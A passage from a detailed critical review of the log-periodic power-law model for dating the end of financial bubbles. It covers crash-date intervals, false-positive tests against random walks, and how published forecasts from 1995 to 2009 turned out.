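2. Keep it fixed, refit the other six parameters, and record the smallest sum of squared errors, S(tc).
3. Repeat this for every candidate date, for example from 50 days before the last price to 150 days after it.
4. Convert the sums into relative likelihoods, R(tc) = (S_min/S(tc))^(n/2), where n is the number of prices. The best date has R = 1.
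5. Correct R for the uncertainty in the other six parameters.
6. Keep every date whose corrected R is above 0.05.

With 120 prices and no correction, a date would stay in the interval as long as its S was no more than about 5% above the minimum. Step 5 is necessary because step 2 treats the refitted parameters as if they were known exactly, which can make the date look too certain. The correction adjusts the likelihood of each date for how precisely the prices determine the other parameters at that date. It comes from the statistician Ole Barndorff-Nielsen, and Filimonov and colleagues calculate it with an approximation by Thomas Severini.

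Their main example is the Shanghai Composite index, which peaked on 12 June 2015 and had lost 32% by 8 July. They fitted the 180 calendar days up to the peak and found two dates that fit almost equally well:

| | 18 June 2015 | 8 July 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared errors | 0.0604 | 0.0597 |
| ω | 5.85 | 7.18 |
| Relative likelihood before the correction | 0.64 | 1 |
| Relative likelihood after the correction | 1 | 0.91 |

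The best date by least squares is 8 July, which turned out to be the day of the first low after the crash. The correction puts the other date first, but by too little to justify preferring either. It also affects the interval less than the best date. Filimonov and colleagues found that the 5% intervals with and without the correction agree rather well, here and in many other cases.

In this example, the usual requirement that ω be at least 6 would discard 18 June, the date closer to the actual peak, even though the interval for ω near that solution runs from 5.47 to 6.07. Filimonov and colleagues therefore reject a fit only when the whole interval of a parameter lies outside the limits. They found that the stricter, usual filter wrongly removes a substantial number of believable dates. Step 3 of the usual procedure applies this stricter filter, so it can remove part of the range before anyone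 calculates a percentage.

The 5% cutoff does not produce a 95% interval. In a simple problem with independent errors, the interval would cover the true value 98.6% of the time. Filimonov and colleagues assume independent errors, but real residuals persist. If they persisted as in the 1987 case, the true standard error of a slow trend would be nearly six times the calculated one, and the interval would cover the true value only about a third of the time. This illustration is pessimistic, since residuals probably fade faster in a 180-day window than in an 834-day one.

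They do not claim any particular coverage. They call the result a likelihood interval and argue that, because each bubble is unique, a confidence interval would require a "many-worlds interpretation" in which the same bubble happens again and again. This is not a convincing reason to leave coverage unmeasured. A forecaster who issues intervals for 50 different bubbles can count how many contained the date the bubble ended, and a researcher can do the same with artificial series.

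In *Are Bitcoin Bubbles Predictable?*, Wheatley, Sornette and colleagues (2018) account for the persistence with a profile likelihood that lets part of each day's error carry over to the next. They consider the resulting intervals more realistic than those that assume independent errors. They fitted four Bitcoin bubbles and report that the intervals for the crash time were consistent with the actual corrections. Even four hits out of four would be weak evidence, because if each interval had only a 60% chance of containing the crash time, all four would contain it 13% of the time.

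### Choosing the start date by rule

Another way to handle disagreement between windows is to pick the best one. Demos and Sornette do this with a correction for window length, which they apply to windows of 30 to 1,600 trading days.

They tested it on one artificial bubble, built from a fit to the S&P 500 before 1987, with a known start in July of a fictitious year. With data ending a year after the start, the method dated the start about two months too early, but it settled on the right month as the end of the bubble approached. On the real S&P 500, it dated the start of the 1987 bubble to March 1984, 16 months before the start date Sornette, Johansen and Bouchaud used in 1996. Demos and Sornette judge such dates by whether they match the ones a person would choose by eye.

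The rule stops the analyst from choosing a start date that gives a convenient tc. But it leaves only one window and one fitted tc, which hides the disagreement between windows without reducing the uncertainty. A trustworthy interval would have to account for the chance that the rule picked the wrong start date.

### What has anyone measured about coverage?

Measuring coverage takes many series with a known end. The researcher calculates an interval for each series and counts how many intervals contain the true date. None of the following papers reports that count for tc:

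| Paper | Artificial series | Real cases | What it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | none | two bubbles, each in two Chinese indices | whether the peak fell within the range |
| Sornette and colleagues | 200 for each of two noise types | none for the interval | mean and standard deviation of the fitted date |
| Brée and colleagues | 1,000 | none for the interval | mean and standard deviation of the fitted date |
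| Filimonov and colleagues | one | three bubbles | whether the intervals close in on the end |
| Demos and Sornette | 20,000 straight-line series and one bubble | three indices | the start date only |

Two hundred series are enough to estimate the coverage of an 80% interval to within about three percentage points, so Sornette and colleagues and Brée and colleagues both had enough artificial data to do so. The closest figure to a coverage estimate comes from the 2010 preprint by Brée and colleagues, where the standard deviation implies 50% coverage for the 80% interval.

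In the single artificial bubble of Filimonov and colleagues, the noise was 3% a day and independent from day to day, which makes it easy to average out. Even so, they could not identify the end date from 192 or 161 days before it, partly because they searched only 150 days ahead. At 131 and 100 days before the end, the windows longer than 300 to 400 days agreed on the right date, and at 70 and 39 days the shorter windows did too.

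The method worked less well on real bubbles, because windows of different lengths kept giving different dates. Filimonov and colleagues attribute this to the formula being only an approximation of how prices move. They report that Shanghai windows of 400 to 500 days had found the June 2015 peak by April. But on the day of the peak, they found no stable dates from windows longer than 350 days, and for windows above 550 days the best date lay beyond the search limit, which made the intervals meaningless. For the Nasdaq, windows of 100 to 350 days gave April 2000 two months ahead, which they call the true peak, although the index had its highest close on 10 March. A forecaster has to choose window lengths before knowing which ones will give the right date.

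Coverage is also harder to judge on real bubbles because the model allows a crash before tc. In the earlier example, a bubble with m = 0.33 is still intact 100 days before tc. An interval reaching 30 days either side of the true tc would contain a crash only 39% of the time. In 37% of cases the crash would come earlier, and in 24% there would be none. An interval can therefore contain tc and still miss about half of the crashes, so a forecaster has to say whether it is meant to contain tc or the crash.

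### The confidence indicator

*Real-time prediction and post-mortem analysis of the Shanghai 2015 stock market bubble*, by Sornette, Demos and colleagues, introduced a confidence indicator that does not give a crash date. Its value on a given day is the share of fitting windows ending that day whose fits pass a set of filters. Shu and colleagues use 125 windows, from 650 down to 30 trading days in steps of five. *Detection of Chinese Stock Market Bubbles with LPPLS Confidence Indicator* (2019) uses 141. An analyst can update the indicator daily because it needs only prices up to that day.

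The filters differ between papers:

| Filter | Demos and Sornette | Filimonov and colleagues | Shu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| m | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.01 to 0.99 |
| ω | 6 to 13 | 6 to 13 | 2 to 25 |
| tc | within one window length of the last price, before or after | no fixed limit | at most a fifth of the window length after the last price |
| m·abs(B)/(ω·abs(C)), which must be at least about 1 to keep crash risk from going negative | no limit | at least 0.8 | at least 1 |
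| Oscillations | no further test | no further test | about one full cycle or more, and a significant result in a test for periodic signals |
| Residuals | no test | no test | at most 20% of the price, and fading over time |

Filimonov and colleagues relax the fourth limit to 0.8 because real crashes take weeks or months, but the theory assumes a single instantaneous drop. Shu and colleagues give two versions of the oscillation condition, which correspond to 0.8 and 1.25 full cycles.

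For the S&P 500, their indicator reached 16% around the crash of February 2020, when 20 of the 125 windows passed. This figure is the share of windows that passed, not the probability of a crash or a statistical confidence level. Neighbouring windows share nearly all their prices, so 20 passing windows are much weaker evidence of a bubble than 20 independent signs would be. The level that counts as a signal is also a matter of judgement. Shu and colleagues suggest that a value such as 10% shows a robust pattern, but they also find a clear bubble in the S&P MidCap 400 and the Russell 2000, two indices of smaller companies, where the indicator peaked at 7.2% and 6.4%. Measuring how often such signals come before a crash would require data from many bubbles.

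The indicator also leaves out the fitted dates. Twenty passing fits raise it to 16% whether their dates all fall in the same week or are spread over six months. Gerlach, Demos and Sornette (2018), in *Dissection of Bitcoin's Multiscale Bubble History from January 2012 to February 2018*, therefore report the dates alongside it. They fit the model to 691 windows of 30 to 720 days, group the fitted dates with the k-means algorithm, and treat each cluster as a possible scenario.

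Clustering the fitted dates is better than giving one interval when the dates fall into separate groups, because the middle of such an interval may be a date that hardly any fit supports. But the number of windows in a cluster is not a probability. On the day of the Shanghai peak in 2015, fits to windows of up to 160 days gave an end date of about that day, while fits to windows of 180 to 350 days gave dates either 20 to 30 or 60 to 90 days later. With the same prices, an analyst would have found the earliest date best supported after fitting mostly short windows, but not after fitting mostly long ones.

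## Do the same fits appear where there is no log-periodic pattern?

Every interval for tc is valid only if the prices contain a log-periodic pattern. If they don't, the search still returns an exponent, a log-frequency and a date, but the date is meaningless. One way to test the procedure is to run it on series that certainly have no such pattern and count how often it detects one.

### How a random walk comes to look like a bubble

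A random walk with daily shocks of 1% and an upward drift that doubles the price over 1,000 days has no log-periodic pattern, but the log-periodic formula will almost always fit it closely. A straight line through the log price explains roughly 90% of the variance, because most of the variance comes from the rise. The rest is mostly a few long swings around the line, and the formula can bend the line with its power law and follow the swings with its cosine.

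The swings must also get shorter towards the end, but this often happens by chance. If the gaps between troughs come in random order, each gap will be shorter than the one before it half the time with two gaps, one time in six with three, and one time in 24 with four. One or two visible cycles are therefore weak evidence, especially if the analyst can choose which dips count as troughs.

Feigenbaum (2001), in *A Statistical Analysis of Log-Periodic Precursors to Financial Crashes*, found a close fit in real prices where no crash followed. Feigenbaum fitted an extended, nine-parameter version of the formula to the S&P 500 before its large falls of 1974, 1987, 1997 and 1998. Feigenbaum then picked a fall of about 1% at random, a drop of 0.84% in December 1985, and fitted the 17 months up to the end of October 1985. The R² was 0.944, higher than the 0.932 before the crash of October 1974.

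In *Significance of log-periodic precursors to financial crashes*, Sornette and Johansen (2001) replied that they would never have accepted the 1985 fit, because its exponent was 3.53. They also rejected the 1974 fit, because B had the wrong sign for a bubble. Both objections are correct under their rules, but they imply that a close fit alone is not evidence of the pattern. All the evidence must therefore come from the filters, and the relevant figure is how often a series without the pattern passes them.

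In an early count, Feigenbaum and Freund simulated a random walk of 10,000 days and found 17 stretches that met their definition of log-periodic. They found three in real prices from 1980 to 1994, about 3,800 trading days. The random walk produced the pattern about twice as often per day as the market did, but crashes followed the pattern sooner in the market.

Sornette and Johansen co-wrote a study of how noise can imitate log-periodicity in earthquake aftershocks, *Artifactual log-periodicity in finite size data* (2000). It explains that adding up random shocks weakens fast fluctuations and strengthens slow ones, so the running total tends to show a slow oscillation. The most probable frequency of this oscillation depends on how much logarithmic time the data cover. In their reply to Feigenbaum, Sornette and Johansen argue that the effect does not arise in share prices, because it needs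 observations that become denser towards tc, while prices arrive at regular intervals.

Their argument concerns spurious oscillations in a spectrum, so a flexible curve might still follow a random walk. Proponents often support a fit with a Lomb periodogram, which measures the strength of each frequency in unevenly spaced data, but this test can also mislead. *Significance of log-periodic signatures in cumulative noise* computes periodograms for 1,000 random walks of 500 steps, placed on a logarithmic time axis. Leaving out one correction term produced spurious peaks at several frequencies. Feigenbaum adds that the periodogram is not an independent check when the analyst has already used the fitted curve to choose tc and remove the trend.

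### The dispute over daily changes

Feigenbaum proposed testing daily changes instead of prices, which avoids most of the wandering. In the economic derivation, the expected daily gain is κh(t), so if the crash risk h(t) oscillates, the daily changes must oscillate too. Daily changes are also much easier to test because they are far less correlated from one day to the next. For the S&P 500 from 1980 to 1987, the correlation between consecutive days was 0.9994 for log-prices and 0.15 for daily changes.

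Feigenbaum fitted the daily changes with a power-law term, an oscillating term, a constant drift, and corrections for weekends and holidays. To see how strong an oscillation chance alone would produce, Feigenbaum ran the same procedure on 20 random walks with the same mean and variance as the index:

| Data | Daily changes | Fitted date | Random walks with an oscillation at least as strong |
|---|---|---|---|
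| January 1980 to September 1987 | 1,958 | 7 October 1987 | 1 of 20 |
| January 1980 to 5 June 1986 | 1,624 | 19 June 1986 | 5 of 20 |

With all the data, the oscillation was on the edge of statistical significance at the usual 5% level. Without the last 16 months (the paper says "the last year"), it was not significant, and the fitted date was two weeks after the data ended, 16 months before the crash. Feigenbaum also applied tc, m, ω and the other nonlinear parameters from the full data to the shorter series. In that case, 14 of the 20 random walks did at least as well. Feigenbaum concluded that the full fit had picked up some structure in the final months, which need not be log-periodic.

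Twenty simulations are too few to support the contrast between the two rows. If one of the 20 random walks matches the real oscillation, the true share could be from 0.1% to 25%. If five do, it could be from 9% to 49%, which overlaps the first range.

Sornette and Johansen objected that the data nearest tc carry most of the signal. Dropping the last 15%, they wrote, is like studying a phase transition without the measurements closest to the critical point. A count of the cycles supports them. In *When Is Log-Periodic Power-Law Analysis Useful for Predicting Network Collapse?*, the number of cycles in a window is

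N = (ω/2π) · ln(time from first price to tc / time from last price to tc)

If ω = 6.36 and tc is the day of the 1987 crash, Feigenbaum's full data contain about five cycles and the shortened data fewer than two. The last 16 months contain only a sixth of the prices but about two-thirds of the cycles.

The same argument rules out a forecast made a year ahead. A window of 750 trading days that ends 250 days before tc contains 1.4 cycles, which a random walk can easily imitate. Sornette and Johansen agree that a prediction so far in advance was "not warranted", and say that their own predictions used data ending at most a few months before the actual tc.

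A forecaster, however, does not know how far away tc is. In June 1986, the only available estimate was the fitted date, which put tc two weeks ahead. Anyone who trusted it would have thought the data already reached the critical region. Sornette and Johansen say they would have rejected this fit for another reason. One of the extra parameters in the extended formula, the time over which the growth changes character, came out at 1,285 years. Rejecting such fits might have prevented a false alarm in 1986, but it would not have given the right date.

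In *More on A Statistical Analysis of Log-Periodic Precursors to Financial Crashes* (2001), Feigenbaum replied that the shortened series was a fair test because the aim was to find out whether the oscillation was present throughout the data. Feigenbaum pointed out that proponents themselves often drop the last weeks or months before a crash, which are closer to tc than most of the data in dispute. Feigenbaum also complained that nobody could reproduce Sornette and Johansen's results, because they had written that they were "obviously not going to divulge our technique and methodology for crash prediction".

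Neither side asked how strong an oscillation this test could detect. Suppose a bubble doubles the price over 750 trading days, with m = 0.33 and the strongest oscillations that keep the crash risk from going negative. If daily noise is 0.9%, roughly its level in the S&P 500 of the early 1980s, and the data end 20 days before tc, the estimated oscillation in the daily changes would average about 1.8 times its standard error. That is slightly below the usual threshold of 2, even if the analyst knew tc, m, ω and φ in advance. A bubble that followed the theory exactly could therefore fail the test about half the time. Feigenbaum's negative result is thus weak evidence against the model, and the borderline result with all the data is weak evidence for it.

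### Which artificial market is the right comparison?

The two sides also disagreed about what a simulation can prove. Johansen, Ledoit and Sornette had generated 1,000 artificial series of 400 weeks with a GARCH model, in which large price moves tend to follow large moves. Only two passed their filters. Sornette and Johansen took this to reject the idea that GARCH noise produces the pattern, with 99.8% confidence.

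Feigenbaum replied that the simulation rules out only one of the countless ways prices could arise. But if a random walk does produce the pattern, no special mechanism is needed to explain it. This distinction is valid, but Feigenbaum applied it to a random-walk result based on 20 simulations.

Real prices can also serve as a comparison. Johansen and colleagues fitted the model to 50 randomly chosen 400-week windows of the Dow Jones index between 1910 and 1996. Eleven fits matched prices about as closely as those for 1929 and 1987, and six of these also had parameters in the accepted range. All six came from periods before the crashes of 1929, 1962 and 1987. This is better evidence for the model than the GARCH test because it requires no assumption about how prices behave. But the windows overlap, covering each year between four and five times on average, so the six successes represent only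 three crashes. Feigenbaum doubted that a single century of prices could supply enough independent windows.

### A Bayesian comparison with a random walk

Chang and Feigenbaum (2004), in *A Bayesian Analysis of Log-Periodic Precursors to Financial Crashes*, compared the two explanations directly. For each model, they averaged the probability of the observed prices over all combinations of parameters, weighting each combination by its prior probability. The ratio of the two averages is the Bayes factor. A factor of 2 in favour of a model doubles the odds that it is true. A flexible model gets no automatic advantage, because the many parameter combinations that describe the prices badly lower its average.

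Their rival to the log-periodic model was a random walk with constant drift. The data were S&P 500 prices from January 1983 to 16 October 1987, the last trading day before the crash. They used wide priors, which an undecided economist might choose, and narrow ones, centred on the curve that fits the prices best. They also measured time both in calendar days and in trading days. At first they left out the probability of a crash, as curve fitting does. In a second round they included it, giving the random walk a constant chance of 1 in 9,190 per day of a crash of the size seen in 1987. The last column below converts four of their results into the probability that the log-periodic model is true, for someone who starts at 50%:

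| Priors and time scale | Crash included? | Bayes factor for the log-periodic model | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide, trading days | no | 0.75 | 43% |
| Narrow, calendar days | no | 0.0066 | 0.7% |
| Wide, trading days | yes | 1.96 | 66% |
| Narrow, calendar days | yes | 0.05 | 5% |

The log-periodic model does worst with the parameters obtained by curve fitting. One reason is that the parameter A lets a curve fit start at any level, while the model has to start from the actual first price. When Chang and Feigenbaum made the best curve start at that price, its squared error rose from 1.76 to 9.12. In the economic model, shocks also accumulate in the price, so the curve closest to the prices is not the most probable one.

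Including the crash helps the model, because its crash risk rises as tc approaches. A factor of 1.96 is small, though, and the study included the 1987 bubble only because it was already known to have ended in a crash. The oscillations also contributed nothing to the gain. With wide priors, the data barely changed the probable values of ω, the size of the oscillations and the phase. The average ω, for example, moved from 6.40 to 6.43.

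The data were hardly more informative about the date. With wide priors and no crash probabilities, the distribution of tc stayed close to its prior, except that the days just after the last price became less likely. This happened even though the prices ran up to the weekend before the crash, the best data a forecaster could have had. The result is more pessimistic than those from tests on artificial series that do contain the pattern, probably because those tests used noise that fades or averages out.

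Chang and Feigenbaum's evidence counts against the economic derivation of the log-periodic pattern, but they do not conclude that the pattern is useless as a warning. It could still precede crashes for some other reason. They suggest that analysing many bubbles together might reveal more about the oscillations than analysing one, if all bubbles share the same ω.

### Residuals that return to zero

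If prices follow the log-periodic curve during a bubble, their deviations from it should die out. In a random walk, a deviation from any fixed curve has no tendency to shrink. In *The volatility-confined LPPL model*, Lin, Ren and Sornette (2014) built this distinction into a version of the model in which the deviations are mean-reverting, meaning they are pulled back towards zero.

*Log-periodicity* (Grobys, 2025) describes a check that used artificial price series built from GARCH returns. The formula was fitted to each series, and fits whose parameters lay within accepted limits were kept. Their residuals were then tested for mean reversion with the augmented Dickey–Fuller (ADF) test. About 0.2% of the series passed both steps, which looks like an excellent false-positive rate.

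The ADF test measures how strongly a series tends to revert to its mean. A more negative statistic indicates a stronger tendency. According to the standard table, a random walk produces a statistic below −2.57 only 1% of the time, so many researchers treat a lower value as proof of mean reversion.

Grobys's objection is that the table applies to a series that someone has observed, and residuals are not such a series. The computer has already bent the curve through the middle of the prices, so the residuals cross zero often even if the prices are a random walk. The right cutoff has to come from random series that have gone through the same fitting. Grobys obtained it as follows:

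1. Take the real returns of an index and draw from them at random, with replacement, until the new series is as long as the old one. This keeps the size and frequency of large moves but destroys any pattern in their order.
2. Turn the random returns into a price series.
3. Fit the formula with the same limits, starting values and rules as for the real prices.
4. Run the ADF test on the residuals.
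5. Repeat 1,000 times.

The S&P 500 supplied two samples, one monthly and one daily, and gold futures supplied a third:

| Sample | ADF statistic, real prices | Random series below −2.57 | Corrected 1% cutoff | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500, monthly, 1871–2022 | −3.23 | 84.8% | −5.24 | 0.596 |
| S&P 500, daily, 1980–86 | −2.62 | 82.8% | −5.19 | 0.813 |
| Gold futures, daily, 2015–24 | −4.62 | 81.0% | −5.05 | 0.058 |

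At the 1% level, the test gave a false positive more than 80% of the time, and at the 5% level, between 94.7% and 96.9% of the time. By the standard table, all three real samples are significant at the 1% level. The corrected p-value is the share of random series whose residuals return to zero at least as strongly as the real ones. For the daily S&P 500 it is 81.3%, so by this measure most random series look at least as log-periodic as the index did in the seven years up to the end of 1986. After the correction, only gold comes close to significance.

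Drawing returns one at a time also removes the clustering of calm and turbulent periods, which could have affected the result. Grobys therefore repeated the exercise on the monthly data with blocks of returns averaging 13 months, and the distribution of the statistic hardly changed.

### What the 84.8% measures

The figures of 0.2% and 84.8% are compatible because they count different things. Lin, Ren and Sornette first discarded fits with implausible parameters, whereas Grobys forced every fit to stay within the parameter limits and then tested all of them. In the random monthly series, at least 10% of the fits had m at its upper limit of 0.9, and at least 10% had ω at its lower limit of 5. A careful analyst would discard many of these fits.

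The 84.8% is thus the false-positive rate of the residual test alone. Passing this test adds almost no evidence, so the parameter filters must account for nearly all the rejections in the GARCH study. Nobody in this exchange ran the complete set of filters on resampled returns, which would give the false-positive rate that a user of the model needs.

The random fits do raise a doubt about one of those filters, the one on ω. Proponents regard the clustering of ω around 6.36 ± 1.56 before crashes as a sign of a common mechanism. In Grobys's random daily series, which contain no such mechanism, ω averaged 6.22 for the S&P 500 and 6.30 for gold, with standard deviations of 1.26 and 1.50. The search probably caused much of the clustering, since every fit started from ω = 6 and could not go below 5. When Grobys fitted the real monthly data from random starting points, the median ω was 11.3. A value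 near 6 is therefore not evidence of log-periodicity unless the analyst shows that the same search does not also return it for random series.

Another limit of the study is that a single ADF test on a long sample can easily miss a short bubble at the end, so a high p-value does not prove that there was none. Grobys also ran a standard test for explosive growth on the daily S&P 500 prices, and it detected none either.

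The choice of samples also matters. The daily sample ends 202 trading days before the October 1987 crash. With ω = 6.36 and tc on the day of the crash, it contains only 2.3 cycles, and Sornette and Johansen could repeat their 2001 objection that the informative data are missing. The monthly sample covers 151 years, which few analysts would call one bubble.

The test also doesn't measure whether fitted dates are right, and the dates the study reports are not reassuring. For the daily sample, Grobys's fit put tc 109 trading days after the last price, while earlier fits to the same sample, by Sornette and by Grobys, put it 158 and 294 days after. The median for the random series was 188 days, closer to the actual crash than any of the three. Although that is a coincidence, it is a reason not to give much weight to one accurate date.

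For the monthly data, Grobys started the search from 500 random points, and 263 of the searches converged. The fitted crash dates ranged from about two and a half years after the last price to 152 years after it, the latest date allowed. Half of the converged fits had a squared error within about 0.1% of the best fit's.

### Counting cycles

The study of network collapse looks for a test that real log-periodic series pass and others fail. Closeness of fit cannot distinguish them, as its high R² values for power-law and logistic curves showed. Requiring at least three cycles was not enough either. In 40 artificial series of each type, that rule alone gave false positives for 85% of plain power laws and 60% of pure noise series, because the search had selected a high ω, which produced spurious cycles.

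*When Is Log-Periodic Power-Law Analysis Useful for Predicting Network Collapse?* therefore combines four conditions:

- The window contains at least three cycles.
- A Lomb periodogram of what remains after a plain power-law fit shows a peak that noise would produce at most once in 1,000 cases.
- Adding the oscillations removes at least 10% of the variance that the power law leaves.
- An F-test, which compares the formula with and without the oscillations, gives a value of at least 10.

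The combined test accepted every series that contained the pattern and none of the 200 control series, which were power laws, logistic curves, exponentials, straight lines and pure noise. It detected 85% of oscillations that were 2% of the power-law term and all those of 5% or more. The theory of crash risk allows oscillations of up to about 5% for m = 0.33 and ω = 6.36, so the test is sensitive enough for a bubble that obeys the theory, at least at the noise level of these series.

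However, none of the five control types is a random walk, the type of series that share prices most resemble. The periodogram and the F-test both normally assume that errors are unrelated from day to day. In a random walk they are related, so these two conditions could fail in the same way as the ADF test did on Grobys's series. Running the four conditions on resampled returns would show whether they do, but the study covers only communication networks.

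The three-cycle condition would also severely restrict when forecasts can be made. With ω = 6.36, three cycles fit into a window only if its first price is about 19 times as far from tc as its last. A window of 750 trading days meets this condition only if it ends within the last 41 days before tc, or within the last 107 days if ω = 9.06, the value that corresponds to λ = 2. An analyst who insists on three cycles would have to wait until a few weeks or months before tc to make a forecast, and could tell when that point had arrived only from the fitted date.

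## How did dates published in advance turn out?

An analyst who publishes a date in advance cannot end the data at the peak or pick the filters that give the best answer. Proponents of the log-periodic model have made such forecasts since 1995. Most came without a rule for deciding whether they were right, so supporters and critics have disagreed about what was predicted and whether it happened.

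### A bet on Japanese bonds, 1995

In 1995 Sornette told Jean-Pierre Aguilar, of the fund company CFM, that a log-periodic analysis pointed to a crash in Japanese government bonds. Aguilar bought $1,000,000 of put options, which gain value when prices fall. The sum was less than 1% of the money CFM managed. Laloux and colleagues, including Aguilar, later reported that no crash came and that only delicate trading avoided a loss. They disclosed the bet because Sornette and co-workers had written about a later, successful trade without mentioning this one.

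Their account put the purchase in early May and the forecast crash at the end of that month. Johansen objected that the forecast was for August, and that the later decline in the bonds was large enough to count as a crash. In their *Reply to Johansen's comment*, Laloux, Potters and colleagues accepted the later date, since their records showed trades from 13 July onwards, but did not accept that a crash had happened. Johansen called the decline a crash because it was too large for a curve fitted to ordinary market falls. They answered that no convincing theory supports that curve, and that other studies find large falls to be more common than it implies. They added that the bonds had risen by more just before the decline than they lost in it. As an example of a bond crash in the usual sense, they cited October 1998, when German government bond futures fell by 6.7 and 5.2 times their normal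 daily movement on two consecutive days.

In *Remarks on reply to Johansen's comment*, Johansen conceded that the Japanese bonds had not had a conventional crash, but wrote that their price had still declined unusually fast. Sornette's side, he added, had considered the experiment a partial success because the options lost no money. Johansen also stressed that the forecasts are probabilities and that crashes generally come before the fitted date.

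With these allowances, few outcomes could count as a failed prediction. A trader who buys put options faces a stricter test, because the options expire worthless if the price does not fall far enough in time.

### The fall of October 1997

The S&P 500 lost about 7% on 27 October 1997. The Liège group, which uses the logarithmic version of the formula, had announced its forecast in the Belgian magazine *Tendances* on 18 September. Sornette and co-workers reported afterwards that a bet on options had paid 5 to 1.

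Laloux and colleagues pointed out that, if the options were fairly priced, such a payout implies about a 20% chance of the fall, which is how often a trader with no skill would win this bet. If the bond bet had the same odds, that trader would win at least one of the two bets 36% of the time.

They also tested the pattern without fitting a curve, by using the gaps between the main troughs of the S&P 500 to predict the next gap:

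1. The gaps up to August 1997 were 403, 182 and 97 days.
2. Each gap was therefore 0.45 or 0.53 times as long as the one before.
3. Multiplying 97 by these factors gives 44 and 52 days, so the next gap should be 48 ± 4 days.
4. The observed gap, from the August trough to the October fall, was 44 days.

Laloux and colleagues had made this calculation before October but judged the evidence too weak to bet on, which they later called a missed opportunity. The same rule then implied another trough about 20 days later, at the end of November, and perhaps one more 9 days after that, but neither occurred.

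This is a serious problem for the forecast. It correctly predicted a fall in late October, but neither interpretation of that fall fits what the index did next. In the log-periodic formula, the troughs get closer together as they approach tc, and no single trough marks it. The gaps between troughs up to August put tc another 36 to 67 trading days after the October fall, between mid-December 1997 and early February 1998. The fall could have been a crash before tc, which the economic derivation allows. But a crash ends the bubble in that derivation, and the S&P 500 rebounded the next day and reached a new high about a month later. The fall could instead have been one more trough in a continuing bubble, but then the November trough should have followed, and it did not.

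Two other physicists, Gluzman and Yukalov, reported predicting the October fall with a related method. They then forecast that the S&P 500 would lose 13% in March 1998, but it rose 5%. When Laloux and colleagues ran the method on monthly prices from 1990 to early 1998, its average error was between 5.8% and 12.3%, depending on how many past months it used. Assuming the price would stay the same gave an average error of 2.8%.

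### The Nikkei in 1999 and the S&P 500 in 2002

Sornette and co-workers also apply the formula to falling markets, which they call anti-bubbles. They replace tc − t with t − tc, so tc is the start of the decline and the oscillations slow over time. An anti-bubble forecast therefore gives the future path of the price instead of an end date.

Johansen and Sornette published a forecast for Japan's Nikkei index in January 1999. According to Swissinfo's *Test may burst myth around financial bubbles*, Sornette correctly forecast that the index would recover by the end of that year.

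Sornette and Zhou (*The US 2000-2002 Market Descent*, 2002) then did the same for the S&P 500, with data up to 24 August 2002. They expected the index to rise until the end of 2002 or early 2003, then fall steeply to a low in the first half of 2004. The fits were unusually stable. Starting the data at ten different dates from March to December 2000 gave nearly the same parameters and forecast, and put the start of the anti-bubble around 9 August 2000.

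LeCompte, in *When Stock Market Models Crash*, an investment analyst's review, compared the published curve with the index:

| Time | Forecast of August 2002 | Actual S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2003 | rise to about 1,000 | about 1,000 in June |
| Mid-2004 | below 700 | above 1,100 |
| Mid-2005 | about 800 | about 1,200 |

The ten fits had agreed with one another, and all of them were wrong.

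Johansen, who had introduced anti-bubbles with Sornette, criticised the method soon after publication. One objection was that Sornette and Zhou no longer required the exponent m to be below 1. They replied in *The US 2000-2003 Market Descent* that a condition on ω detects bubbles better than this limit. By March 2003 they could claim the recovery of late 2002 as a success, but they had missed a severe drop that followed. They attributed the drop to the coming war in Iraq and wrote, "We stand by our prediction". Their monthly updates lowered the forecast for 2004 to just below 600, shortly before the market began its long rise.

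When the rise continued, Zhou and Sornette reported in *Testing the Stability of the 2000 US Stock Market "Antibubble"* that the anti-bubble persisted if the index was measured in pounds, euros or gold. They attributed the difference to the Federal Reserve, whose policy they believed had distorted prices in dollars. In December 2004 Sornette suspended the forecasts and acknowledged that those for the US market "have not been verified". In an explanation quoted by LeCompte, he said the model covers herding among investors but neglects outside influences such as the Federal Reserve, the dollar and foreign investors.

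That distinction is reasonable, but it came only after the forecast had failed. The Federal Reserve had also cut its main interest rate from 6.5% to 1.75% during 2001, so the data that the model fitted so well already covered a period of intervention.

Sornette's group soon returned to the herding explanation. *Fundamental Factors versus Herding in the 2000-2005 US Stock Market and Prediction* reports that an extended log-periodic formula describes the market better than economic factors do, and suggests that the market was "not yet ready for a solid recovery". LeCompte reads the new forecast of May 2005 as putting the index at about 1,080 at the end of that year and 980 at the end of 2006. It closed those years at about 1,250 and 1,420. In 2011, Sornette and colleagues listed the 2002 paper among their advance detections of bubbles and crashes, without mentioning that the forecast had failed.

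### Oil in 2008, China in 2007 and 2009

The group's next forecasts were more successful. Jiang and colleagues, who include Sornette, list the oil peak of July 2008 among the events they identified in advance in public documents. Oil reached about $147 a barrel that month and had fallen below $40 by December. The oil forecast that Drożdż and co-workers made with λ fixed at 2 also came very close to this peak.

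The list also includes house prices in the United States, which peaked in 2006, and in Britain, where the forecasters predicted a peak in mid-2004. British house prices paused around then but went on rising until 2007. The forecast for Britain was a success only if that pause counts as the end of the bubble.

Jiang and colleagues date their first diagnosis of a bubble in Chinese stocks to September 2007. The Shanghai and Shenzhen indices both peaked the next month and later lost more than 70%. The researchers reconstructed their published fits and date ranges for this bubble after the crash.

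The 2009 forecast is the strongest of the early ones. The first of its two intervals, dated 10 July, contained the Shanghai peak, and the second narrowly missed it. The index lost more than a fifth of its value by the end of August. If the peak had been equally likely on any day in the half-year after 10 July, a 31-day interval would have had about a 17% chance of containing it.

Jiang and colleagues add that researchers at the bank BNP Paribas Fortis independently reached similar results. Others can therefore reproduce the method, but both teams fitted the same formula to the same prices, so their results count as one success. LeCompte remained doubtful in *You Should Look at Didier Sornette's Work Again*, concerned about data snooping (choosing rules using the same data that then test them) and the lack of any test of whether an investor could have profited.

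### The Financial Bubble Experiment: how it worked

Laloux and colleagues had asked for systematic reports of both failures and successes. A group around Sornette at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, set out to provide them in 2009. Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2010), in *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, wrote that, to be convincing, it "has to report all cases, be they successes or failures". They wanted to test whether bubbles can be diagnosed before they end, and whether forecasts can bracket the end more reliably than chance. Each round had five steps:

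1. Every week, the group scanned thousands of price series and fitted the log-periodic formula to many windows of each.
2. It selected the assets with the strongest log-periodic pattern.
3. It wrote the forecasts in a document and kept the document private, to avoid legal liability and speculation.
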